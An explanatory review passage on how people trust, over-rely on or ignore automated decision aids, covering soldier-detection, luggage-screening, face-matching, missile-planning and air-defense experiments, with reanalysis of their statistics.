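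The newest proposal is an aid that learns where it fails. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, plan to use software called Cognitive Shadow, which learns to imitate expert decisions and builds a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. So far they have published only results from people working without the software. Thirty-five participants, mostly students, classified vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting warning signs, and were right about 81% of the time. They recognised at least 95% of friendly vessels but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones, and their errors usually favoured the less threatening category. The researchers collected these decisions partly to train the software. If it learns from the participants' choices instead of the correct answers, it could also classify too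 few vessels as suspect, and its estimate of its own reliability would have to account for that.

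## What happens to trust after operators see an aid make mistakes?

Operators who aren't told how reliable an aid is have to judge it by its successes and failures. In the late 1990s, psychologists at Cameron University, Appalachian State University and the US Army Research Laboratory began to study how people form that judgment and how it goes wrong. Their participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, with advice from software or from another person.

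*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) takes two terms from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as underuse of it. The 2001 paper calls it disuse to ignore an aid when relying on it would give better results than working alone, and misuse to rely on the aid when working alone would be better. An operator who classifies 80% of tracks correctly should therefore rely on a 90% reliable aid and ignore a 60% reliable one, if the only choices are relying on the aid or working alone.

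Someone can make commission errors without misusing an aid. An operator who accepts every recommendation from the 90% reliable aid may make a commission error on one track in ten, but would make twice as many errors alone. Disuse is broader than algorithm aversion, since people may ignore good advice only because they overrate their own ability.

### Finding a soldier in under a second

Participants saw about 200 slides for roughly three quarters of a second each. About half showed one soldier, sometimes easy to see and sometimes well camouflaged. The researchers described the aid as a "contrast detector" that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. The aid displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

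In one experiment, participants knew whether a detector was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable and saw its answer before giving their own. Regardless of the detector's reliability, their error rate was 27% when it was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to rely on the detector too much than too little.

The opposite appears true for the best detector, based on the same figures. Over 200 slides with the 90% reliable detector, a participant would have wrongly overridden correct advice about 23 times and followed wrong advice about 5 times. Accepting every answer would have produced 20 errors instead of 28 or 29. With the 60% reliable detector, about 22 of the 37 errors would have come from following wrong advice.

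This calculation is rough because the error rates seem to be averages over all three detectors, and the researchers derived them from a signal detection curve instead of counting wrong answers. A standard conversion to wrong answers gives higher error rates, which makes the participants with the best detector look even worse.

### Refusing a better score

In studies from 1999, the detector's answer appeared only after participants had recorded their own. At the end, the researchers told some participants how many errors they and the detector had made. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose their own decisions. In a related experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of participants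 ignored the aid even though it had made half as many errors as they had.

These choices lowered the participants' expected pay, but probably not by much. If a participant was wrong on 20% of slides and the detector on 10%, the participant would have earned an average of $4.50 by choosing the detector instead of $4.00. Some people may be willing to give up 50 cents to be paid for their own work.

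The participants' written reasons partly support this reading. In one experiment, 23% said they did not trust the detector as much as themselves. Others felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves, and one student wrote that being paid for personal performance seemed more "fair". The moral reason was more common among people whose aid was another person (24 of about 55) than among those with the detector (9 of about 54). In a group whose aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% correctly said that they would not earn more by switching. Their choice was therefore not disuse, but this reason doesn't explain why they preferred themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control.

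They also argue that people tend to misuse an aid when its advice comes before their own decision and to disuse it when the advice comes afterwards. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. One experiment measured errors on each slide, and the other measured a single choice about whose score would earn coupons.

### Why a machine's errors cost it more trust

Before the slides started, the researchers told participants that their aid was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make in 200 trials. On average, participants predicted 14 errors for the software detector and 46 for a human aid, so they expected the software to be right 93% of the time and a person 77% of the time.

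In three experiments by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), nearly 275 students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but were more likely to underuse the automated aids. The researchers explained this by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a prior belief that automation performs almost without error. A detector that made 30 errors would make twice as many as participants expected of software, but fewer than they expected of a person. The schema fits the results, although the researchers inferred it from the gap between what people said and what they did.

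In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) followed trust over time in three more studies with the same kind of slides. At first, participants considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

Trust depends on the kind of error as well as the number. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people detect targets with an aid that erred either only on difficult trials or also on trials that people found easy. Participants who saw errors on easy trials trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, which lowered their overall performance. Missed targets and false alarms by the aid had similar effects.

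A person who makes mistakes on easy images will usually make them on hard ones too, so operators could reasonably lose confidence in a human colleague who did so. But software can fail on an image that looks obvious to a person and still outperform people on images they find hard. Operators who judge it by its errors on easy images will ignore it on the hard ones, where they need it most.

Losing trust can also be useful. In Manzey's life-support simulation, students who had seen an early failure were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. In a 1993 flight-simulation study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants over-relied on automated monitoring when its reliability stayed at 87.5% or 56.25%, but not when it switched between the two every ten minutes. The changes may have made people more sceptical and therefore more vigilant.

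The difference probably arises because Manzey's students could check the readings and work out the fault themselves. In the soldier task, the photograph had already disappeared, so participants who distrusted the detector could only rely on their own judgment, which was often worse than the detector's.

### How an explanation can repair too much

In the 2003 studies, explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. For example, people might be told that the software sometimes mistakes a tree's shadow for a human figure. They then have less reason to take an error as a sign that the software is broken, but they still don't know how often shadows cause errors. The same explanation could be true of a detector that is wrong on 5% of slides and one that is wrong on 40%, so it would correct excessive distrust of the first but encourage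 misuse of the second.

An explanation would be safer if it helped people recognise when the aid was likely to fail. A participant who knew about shadows and could look at the photograph again would have a reason to doubt some answers and accept others, but there is little chance of that when the photograph is shown for less than a second.

Performance feedback is a more selective remedy because accurate figures should raise trust only in aids that have performed well. In a 2000 experiment, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that telling participants about the detector's superior performance, after each slide or at the end, reduced disuse. In 1995, Bliss and colleagues found that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore alarms after false ones. The remedy is limited, though, since most participants in the coupon studies still chose their own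 decisions over the aid's after seeing such figures.

### Perceived utility and effort

Dzindolet and colleagues' 2001 framework tries to explain both misuse and disuse, mainly through perceived utility, which is how reliable people think the aid is compared with how reliable they think they are without it. Making an aid more reliable should not increase dependence on it until people believe it is better than they are. People tend to distort this comparison by overestimating their own performance and, before they have any experience with an aid, by overestimating the aid's performance too.

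Earlier experiments by Lee and Moray support the idea that people make this comparison. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day for three days, and could control each of three subsystems by hand or automatically. Their use of automation depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own. But once they had set a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they rarely switched it during that session, even after a failure. A fall in trust may therefore take some time to affect behaviour.

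The framework's second part concerns effort and draws on research into why people work less hard in groups. People make less effort when they feel that the group doesn't need them or that its success won't benefit them, and when the result isn't worth the trouble. An operator who thinks the aid is better may feel dispensable. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks make the job harder to do by hand, so they should increase dependence on the aid and the risk of misuse.

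High stakes should reduce overreliance on an aid, because people work harder when failure has serious consequences. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that misuse may not occur at all in combat, and that disuse may be the greater problem. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems.

This part of the framework is inconsistent. Dzindolet and colleagues also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their coupon studies. But if higher stakes lead people to do more of the task themselves, disuse of an aid that outperforms them should increase. Perhaps higher stakes also make people think harder about whether to use the aid, but the framework does not separate that decision from the effort people put into the task.

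In *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, Cornelius (2015) varied the reward in a task that simulated soldiers' firing decisions. Participants worked with or without advice from an error-free machine and could earn 0, 3 or 6 credit points for correct decisions. Those with the machine made fewer errors, but the number of points made no significant difference. Credit points are a poor substitute for the risk of death, so applying these results to combat remains speculative.

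### Choosing the worse option knowingly

Feedback cannot help people who already know the aid is better and still reject it. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three causes of bad decisions about using an aid. People may not realise they have a choice, may misjudge which option is better, or may knowingly choose the worse one. Many of the participants who turned down the superior detector probably did so knowingly, because they had seen the scores.

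Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human–Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, tested one reason for such choices. They told participants how many errors the participants and an automated device had made. Some participants then chose whether to rely on themselves or the device, while others chose between another person and the device. Those who could rely on themselves underused the device more (disuse) and over-relied on it less (misuse). Beck and colleagues call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

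Personal investment therefore seems to push people towards their own judgment, whether or not it is better than the aid's. A gunner deciding whether to trust a targeting aid might reject it more readily than a commander choosing between the aid and the gunner, although the experiment did not test military roles.

People can also be reluctant to take advice from other people. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-ray images while receiving advice from both an automated aid and what they believed was another human. Disuse of both advisors was high. Among participants who took advice, those who liked the automation more than the human came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Relative trust in the two advisors did not significantly predict reliance later in the task.

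### Doubt without any errors

An operator can also lose trust in an aid without seeing it fail. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, tested this in a simulated command-and-control task. The 40 participants were military officers who were graduate students at the institute, and Air Force officer cadets. They played weapons directors aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directs fighters towards enemy aircraft. Software recommended how to use the available aircraft. Participants could accept one recommendation with a click, accept all current ones from a menu, or direct aircraft by hand, which took at least three clicks each.

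After training and two 15-minute practice sessions, half of the participants read in a briefing that an information warfare attack had temporarily disabled the software, and that it was working again but its recommendations might not be reliable. The others read a similar briefing that didn't mention an attack. Daly also gave half of each group about two and a half times as many aircraft to handle as the other half, with ten people in each condition. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 6 before the briefing and after the simulation.

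| Condition | Trust before | Trust after | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low load, no warning | 4.99 | 4.72 | 82% |
| Low load, warning | 5.29 | 3.54 | 42% |
| High load, no warning | 5.00 | 4.90 | 84% |
| High load, warning | 4.93 | 3.38 | 62% |

Daly could not alter the software to simulate an attack, so the recommendations did not get worse. The warning alone halved participants' use of them under low load. Daly notes that armed forces could exploit this, because an enemy who suspects an attack may stop trusting a system that works. However, participants who read the warning had good reason to be cautious, and Daly did not compare the groups' scores in the battle, so the thesis does not show whether their caution lowered their scores. Fields (2001) had earlier found that a perceived attack had no effect on trusting behaviour. Participants in that study said they had been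 too busy to contact a source that could verify the information, or had forgotten that they could.

Across Daly's 40 participants, trust after the simulation correlated strongly with use of the recommendations (r = 0.68). Much of that correlation probably comes from the warning, which lowered both trust and use, so it doesn't show that participants given the same briefing used the software more if they trusted it more.

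Among participants who had read the warning, those with more aircraft to manage trusted the recommendations slightly less than those with fewer, but accepted about 50% more of them. Daly concluded that task load weakens the link between trust and use. The evidence for this is borderline. Daly compared the four groups in pairs but did not test whether load had a larger effect after a warning than without one. A test based on the thesis's published averages gives a p-value of about .055, slightly above the usual threshold of .05.

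## Does time pressure make operators depend more on the aid?

In Daly's simulated battle, participants who distrusted the software still accepted more of its recommendations when they had more aircraft to manage. Accepting a recommendation was quicker than directing an aircraft by hand, so they may simply have run short of time.

The usual hypothesis is that people in a hurry rely more on the aid, because accepting advice is quicker than working out an answer. But reading and judging advice also takes time, so they might ignore the aid instead. They might also keep the same method and work faster. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier research in which people facing a deadline sped up, skipped the information they thought least important and searched less. Some also stuck to a method they already knew,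 even a poor one.

Time pressure means having less time for the same problem. Some experiments instead add tasks, which raises workload, or shorten the time people can look at the evidence. These changes can have different effects. Operators with several tasks can accept the aid's advice on one to save time for the others. Operators who barely saw an image have little to check the advice against, however long they think about it.

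### Why people catch fewer errors when they hurry

People may accept more wrong advice under time pressure without depending more on the aid. Suppose an operator accepts a share a of the recommendations without checking and works out the rest alone, with accuracy u. If the aid's reliability is r, overall accuracy is ar + (1 − a)u, and accuracy on trials where the aid is wrong is (1 − a)u. The numbers in the table are invented.

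| Operator | Accuracy when the aid is wrong | Overall, 90% reliable aid | Overall, 60% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has time: accepts 40% unchecked, 90% accurate alone | 54% | 90% | 78% |
| Hurried: accepts 40% unchecked, 75% accurate alone | 45% | 81% | 69% |
| Hurried: accepts 60% unchecked, 75% accurate alone | 30% | 84% | 66% |

The operator in the second row checks as often as before but catches fewer errors, because hurried checking is worse. The operator in the third row also checks less often, which improves overall performance if the aid is more accurate than the hurried operator and worsens it if the aid is less accurate. In both cases, the operator catches fewer of the aid's errors.

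### Replanning a missile strike

Boussemart and colleagues asked 18 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions, but software faults spoiled the data from two. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Participants also had to favour high-priority missions, missiles likely to hit, and ships due back in port soon. They could match missiles by hand or ask the software for a complete plan. Participants knew that the software's plans always met the fixed requirements but were usually not the best possible.

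Each participant did two five-minute scenarios. In one of them, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to replan. Participants called on the automation more in that scenario. When the number of calls was grouped into none, one, and two or more, the estimated odds of being in a higher category were twice as high with the new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42).

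They attributed the increase to time pressure, and showed that the two scenarios had produced similar numbers of calls in the first three and a half minutes, so it is unlikely that one was harder from the start. But the new orders also gave participants a second problem to solve. Someone who likes to start from a computer-generated plan would probably ask for another one after the priorities changed, even with an hour left. The experiment needed a condition with the same change of orders and plenty of time.

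Participants' strategies did not change significantly. The researchers logged mouse actions and counted three common sequences, which made up about 85% of all interactions. In the first, participants browsed, evaluated and selected. The second ended in a manual match. In the third, participants chose a criterion, called the automation and evaluated its match. If people had switched to the automation in large numbers, the third sequence should have become more common. Either the switch was small or 16 people were too few to reveal it. Performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios.

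The interviews fit the rival hypotheses better than the counts do. Some participants never used the automation because they expected to do better by hand, and most of these said learning to use it was not worth the effort. Several realised afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but said they had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best performer in the hurried scenario trusted the software, asked it for a new plan and then changed the assignment of two missiles.

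Because the software never broke a fixed requirement, the experiment measured use of an aid, not automation bias. It shows that people can miss the benefit of an aid by waiting too long to learn how it works.

### One operator and four drones

Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports an earlier MIT experiment that varied the number of unexpected events in a mission. Twelve people, recruited for their drone, military or pilot experience, supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. The drones flew themselves, and participants kept them on schedule, rerouted them around threats and made sure they hit the right targets. Each person did one 30-minute session with 7 events and one with 13, which often came in groups of two or three within a minute.

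Three people worked with each of four levels of decision support:

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Showed the schedule as a table |
| Passive | Showed it as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted predicted periods of high workload and recommended ways to relieve them, such as delaying a strike |
| Super-active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within up to 30 seconds |

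Performance fell in the busier session (F(1, 9.9) = 19.40, p = .001). Scores were significantly lower at the active level, the only one with recommendations, than at the other three levels. Participants at that level also tended to make more requests to delay strikes, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .065).

A request for a delay was nearly certain to be approved if made 15 minutes before the strike and had no chance just before it, so asking early made sense. But the software's predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable than those for the next five, and busy operators treated them all as equally likely. According to the technical report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the display led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule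 when they should have dealt with the immediate future. Fixing one predicted conflict could also create another later.

A recommendation saves time only if acting on it is quicker than working without it. Here, each recommendation could lead to a request, a wait for the reply and another look at the schedule. With three people per level, though, one or two poor performers could have produced much of the difference.

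Operators also destroyed more wrong targets when they were busy. They destroyed seven targets that a text message had removed from the list, compared with one in the quieter session. The 12 participants had nominally 36 chances to make this error in the busier session and 24 in the quieter one, so the rate rose from about 4% to 19%. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that automation bias may have caused the errors at the super-active level, where operators let the computer fire without checking the updated orders. But operators at the manual level, who fired the weapons themselves, also destroyed more wrong targets than those at the passive and active levels. The differences between levels were not significant. Missing a message while busy would explain the errors at both the super-active and manual levels.

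Overloaded operators sometimes neglected part of the task. One concentrated on two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, but left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets.

### Shorter deadlines in target detection

Research by Stephen Rice and colleagues gives the clearest support for the idea that hurried people depend more on an aid. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarise an experiment that Rice and Keller published in 2009. With enough time, participants tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, participants complied with the aid and matched or beat its accuracy.

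Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the time limit and the aid's reliability in a simulated drone task. Time pressure increased dependence, which helped when the aid was highly reliable and hurt when it was not. Tunstall and Rice later found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people could find them without the aid.

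Operators who come to depend on an aid under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure is gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students did two sessions with a 95% reliable aid. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it. This improved their scores, but someone who learned the same habit during a crisis might keep it after the aid had become less reliable.

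These experiments may reveal little about automation bias, which occurs only when better evidence is available. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, note that the time limits in these experiments were much stricter than their own and might have forced people to depend on the aid. If an operator can't finish searching an image, following the aid may be the best choice, even on trials where the aid is wrong.

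Rieger and colleagues used a looser limit and found no sign that time pressure made people depend more on the aid. They gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags by moving a small window across each image. Each person did half of the trials with an 85% reliable aid. Accuracy was 90.4% with the longer limit and 83.7% with the shorter one, and time pressure reduced accuracy about as much with the aid as without it. People with the shorter limit moved the window faster and, when there was no weapon, searched less of the image before giving up.

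Hurried participants had an average sensitivity of 1.96 across aided and unaided trials, compared with 2.81 for participants who had more time. The aid's sensitivity was 2.59, so the hurried group would probably have gained by giving the aid more weight, while the others had little reason to.

Time pressure raised the rate of missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 4.0. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a late answer as "no weapon". In a real system, too, the effect of a late answer depends on the default. A late operator misses a target if the drone needs approval to fire, but lets the weapon fire at Cummings and Mitchell's super-active level.

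### Less time to look

Some experiments limit how long people can see the evidence but not how long they can think. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and then removed them. Participants judged whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. The accuracy figures before advice are calculated from the published averages.

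| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Hua and colleagues describe the larger number of changed answers as greater reliance on the system, but they also note that people who saw the faces briefly were wrong more often, and so disagreed with it more often. Assuming that people disagree with a system this accurate about as often as they are wrong, participants changed their answer in about 48% of disagreements after two seconds of viewing and 46% after ten, so viewing time hardly affected how often they deferred to the system when they disagreed with it.

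The system's wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by 44% at a viewing time of two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The differences were not significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Explanations under a deadline

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether showing an aid's reasoning reduces the effects of time pressure. Participants did the research group's usual vehicle-choice task with either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. In the group's confidence-label experiment, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average under the 25-second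 limit, so a 12-second limit probably cut off many slower decisions.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that Tatasciore and Loft's participants also detected fewer of the recommender's errors under the shorter limit. The invented example shows that this could happen without greater dependence on the aid. In their own experiment, Salatino and colleagues gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide on simulated drone strikes, with and without AI advice. They reported no significant effect of the time limit or the advice on how often participants attacked. They suggest that time pressure may lead to overreliance, but they did not analyse how often participants followed the advice.

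### When an aid protects accuracy

An aid can reduce the harm that hurrying does to performance if it is more accurate than a hurried person and the person uses it. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* tested this with a simulated medical search task. Time pressure worsened the performance of participants who worked alone but not of those who had a highly reliable aid. The aided participants still did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

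The timing of the aid's advice also seems to matter. In two luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2022), participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. The shorter limit reduced accuracy with or without the aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only for people working alone when it came afterwards. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, whereas it did in Rice and Keller's.

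Hua and colleagues also gave the advice after people's first answer, and their results agree. Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered accuracy by about five percentage points before people saw the advice and by about two afterwards. One explanation is that people can use late advice to correct a rushed answer, while those who already have the advice may still spend the available time searching.

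This is a reason to have operators make their own judgment before seeing the aid's advice, but only when there is time for both. Judging first also protects less against wrong advice. In the face experiment, wrong advice led many participants to abandon a correct judgment they had already made.

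## What have air-defense simulations found?

Judging first and consulting the aid afterwards takes time that an air-defense crew may not have. The crew of a warship or missile battery watches a display that shows each aircraft as a track, a symbol with a speed, an altitude and a heading. The crew has to decide what each track is, whether it threatens anything, and what the rules of engagement allow. The evidence is usually incomplete. An aircraft that does not answer an identification signal may still be friendly, and one that leaves a civil air route may have done so by mistake. The evidence also changes, so the crew may need to reassess an aircraft that turns towards the ship, speeds up or switches on its weapons-guidance radar.

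An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 60 km in four minutes. A crew that needs 15 seconds to examine a track properly can examine 16 in that time, and a busy coastal area may contain many more. Software that sorts, colours or dims the tracks therefore partly determines which ones the crew examines.

Some laboratory studies reduce air defense to one person judging one aircraft at a time, as in Crocoll and Coury's aircraft identification task. Every trial has a correct answer, so researchers can easily count errors. Other studies keep the crowded display, the crew and the ambiguity. These simulations may have no agreed correct answer, so researchers ask a panel of experts what the crew should have done.

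### The Navy's test with eight expert teams

The best-known realistic simulations came from the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program. The Navy started the program because a congressional investigation had suggested that stress may have contributed to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the aid that the program developed and an early test of it.

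Researchers in the program first observed experienced crews using their existing displays. Crews confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later. Crews can therefore badly misjudge an aircraft without advice from a machine.

The prototype was meant to reduce how much the crew had to remember without making decisions for them. For a selected track, it showed a plot of altitude and distance over time, the ranges of the weapons on both sides, and a timeline of the actions required by the ship's orders. It also ranked the most important tracks. Another panel showed the software's assessment of the track (a threat, not a threat, or unknown), the evidence for and against it, and the assumptions a person would have to accept to agree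 with it.

Morrison and colleagues say that the system should support decisions, not automate them. It mostly automated information, but by assessing whether a track was a threat, it also took over much of the analysis. A hurried captain could accept a wrong assessment as easily as a wrong recommendation.

Eight expert teams took part, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping missions with many tracks, little time and some deliberately ambiguous aircraft. Teams had the prototype alongside their normal displays in two missions and only the normal displays in the other two, and the researchers varied the order across teams.

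At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks at the early and middle checks, but there was no difference at the late check, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Teams with and without it did not differ in how often they warned aircraft or illuminated them with radar. Some of the experts doubted that warnings and illumination were a useful measure, because a commander who understands the situation well may prefer not to provoke an ambiguous aircraft.

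These results from people who do the job are encouraging, but the statistics are fragile. Morrison and colleagues report only one significant test in full, which found that crews exchanged sensor data aloud less often with the prototype (t(15) = 2.16, p < .05). Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 paired comparisons, but there were only eight teams, and comparisons from the same team are not independent. A t of 2.16 is barely significant with 15 degrees of freedom and would not be significant with seven. The abstract also reports significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show a difference only in some topics of clarification, not in the overall rate.

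Morrison and colleagues describe no condition in which the prototype gave wrong information. Some of its threat assessments may have been wrong, since the scenarios included ambiguous aircraft, but the researchers did not analyse what the teams did in those cases. The test is evidence that well-organised information helps expert crews, but it does not show whether they would notice the system's mistakes.

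### Aids of different quality

Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, varied the quality of an automated aid. Participants used the aid's estimates to help identify aircraft, and some also received information about how it made those estimates. Participants did worse with poorer aids. Those who received the extra information performed significantly better than the others, could compensate for a poor aid, and had trust that better matched the aid's quality.

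The extra information came from the lens model, a method that psychologists use to compare a judge with the thing being judged. Both the true identity of an aircraft and someone's judgment of it depend on cues such as speed and altitude. The model fits one equation that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judgment from the same cues. Accuracy then breaks down as

r = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

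where r is the correlation between judgment and truth, R_e is how well the cues predict the truth, and R_s is how consistently the judge uses the cues. G measures how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting. C covers any agreement that the two equations leave out, and is often close to zero.

The same calculation applies to automated aids. In an invented example, the cues predict identity well (R_e = 0.9) and C is zero. One aid is perfectly consistent but gives too much weight to altitude (R_s = 1, G = 0.6). Another weights the cues correctly but adds random noise (R_s = 0.6, G = 1). Both aids' judgments correlate 0.54 with the truth, so a single reliability figure would not distinguish them. An operator who knows that the first aid overweights altitude can correct its estimates for low-flying airliners, but an operator who knows that the second is noisy can only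 give it less weight. This may be why feedback about an aid's method helped in this task, whereas the general explanations in the camouflaged-soldier experiments raised trust in both good and bad aids.

Because lens-model measures summarise a whole series of judgments, they can show how well people did with a poor aid but not how often they accepted a wrong estimate that other evidence contradicted.

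*Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) reports a Navy experiment that comes closer to testing for omission errors. An algorithm continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Dimming a symbol is like an alerting aid staying silent, because a person who relies on it will stop looking there. The 27 participants, all experienced Navy users, spot-checked the algorithm's ratings, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. They still responded to threats 25% faster than with an ordinary display, and gained most when a threat appeared towards the edge of the screen.

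This outcome is much better than the one in Skitka's flight simulator, where students missed many of the events that the aid failed to announce. The Navy users knew the work, and they could check a dimmed aircraft at a glance because the software left it on the screen. Either difference could explain the result. How reassuring the result is also depends on how many real threats the algorithm dimmed. A stricter cutoff would presumably dim more of them, and Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an experiment intended to compare a medium cutoff with a high one.

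Wright and Kaber (2005) studied teams instead of individuals. Forty pairs did a simulated theater defense task in which software automated different combinations of acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision. When acquiring information was automated, team members supplied more information for each request they made. Automating analysis improved ratings of team coordination. Automating decisions made teams more effective only when the task was easy, and it raised their workload. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, Wright and Kaber favoured automating the earlier stages, but they based this on how automation changed teamwork, not on how people responded to wrong advice.

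Very few air-defense simulations have measured the errors that wrong advice causes. Crocoll and Coury's simulation measured them, as did a later survey experiment in which members of the public identified aircraft. The Navy's test of its prototype did not measure these errors, and the declutter experiment addressed them indirectly.

Part of the reason is that expert crews are scarce, and a convincing mistake surprises a crew only once or twice before they become suspicious. If each of eight teams received one wrong assessment and three acted on it, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 9% to 76%. Researchers who want a precise estimate therefore tend to use students and simple tasks, which let them collect hundreds of failure trials.

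### Experiments and accidents

Much of what air-defense specialists believe about automation comes from experience with the Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe that experience in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer written for the Army Research Laboratory and aimed at commanders, designers and trainers. In both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. But it also had what they call an unacceptable number of friendly-fire engagements, particularly in 2003, which they attribute to the system misclassifying tracks.

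Hawley and colleagues argue that automation turns operators into supervisors, a different job with two main problems. Supervisors lose track of what is happening because they no longer handle each step, and their skills decay from lack of practice. The researchers conclude that armed forces must change how they design systems, support operators, and select and train them. They also concede that nobody understood well what the supervisor's job in air defense involved or how to train people for it.

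The primer's claims about awareness and skill come from general research on automation, much of it on other kinds of work, and the primer does not report an experiment on Patriot crews. Its friendly-fire cases show that a wrong classification can lead to a launch in a real war, which no laboratory experiment can show. They can't show how often automation bias is responsible, because nobody replayed the same tracks to crews without the classification, and the operators may not have been able to know better in the seconds they had. Accident reports also leave out the occasions when an operator noticed a wrong label and held fire.

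The advice to train operators as active supervisors seems sensible, but it is inferred from other fields and a small number of disasters. It would be better supported if someone had trained some crews this way and others conventionally, then compared how many planted errors each group caught.

### The Air Force's AI experiments

The US Air Force has recently tested AI tools with working military operators in a series of two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The events are broader than air defense. They cover battle management, which includes choosing aircraft and weapons for a target and planning how to use them. Companies build software during each event, and crews attempt similar problems without it.

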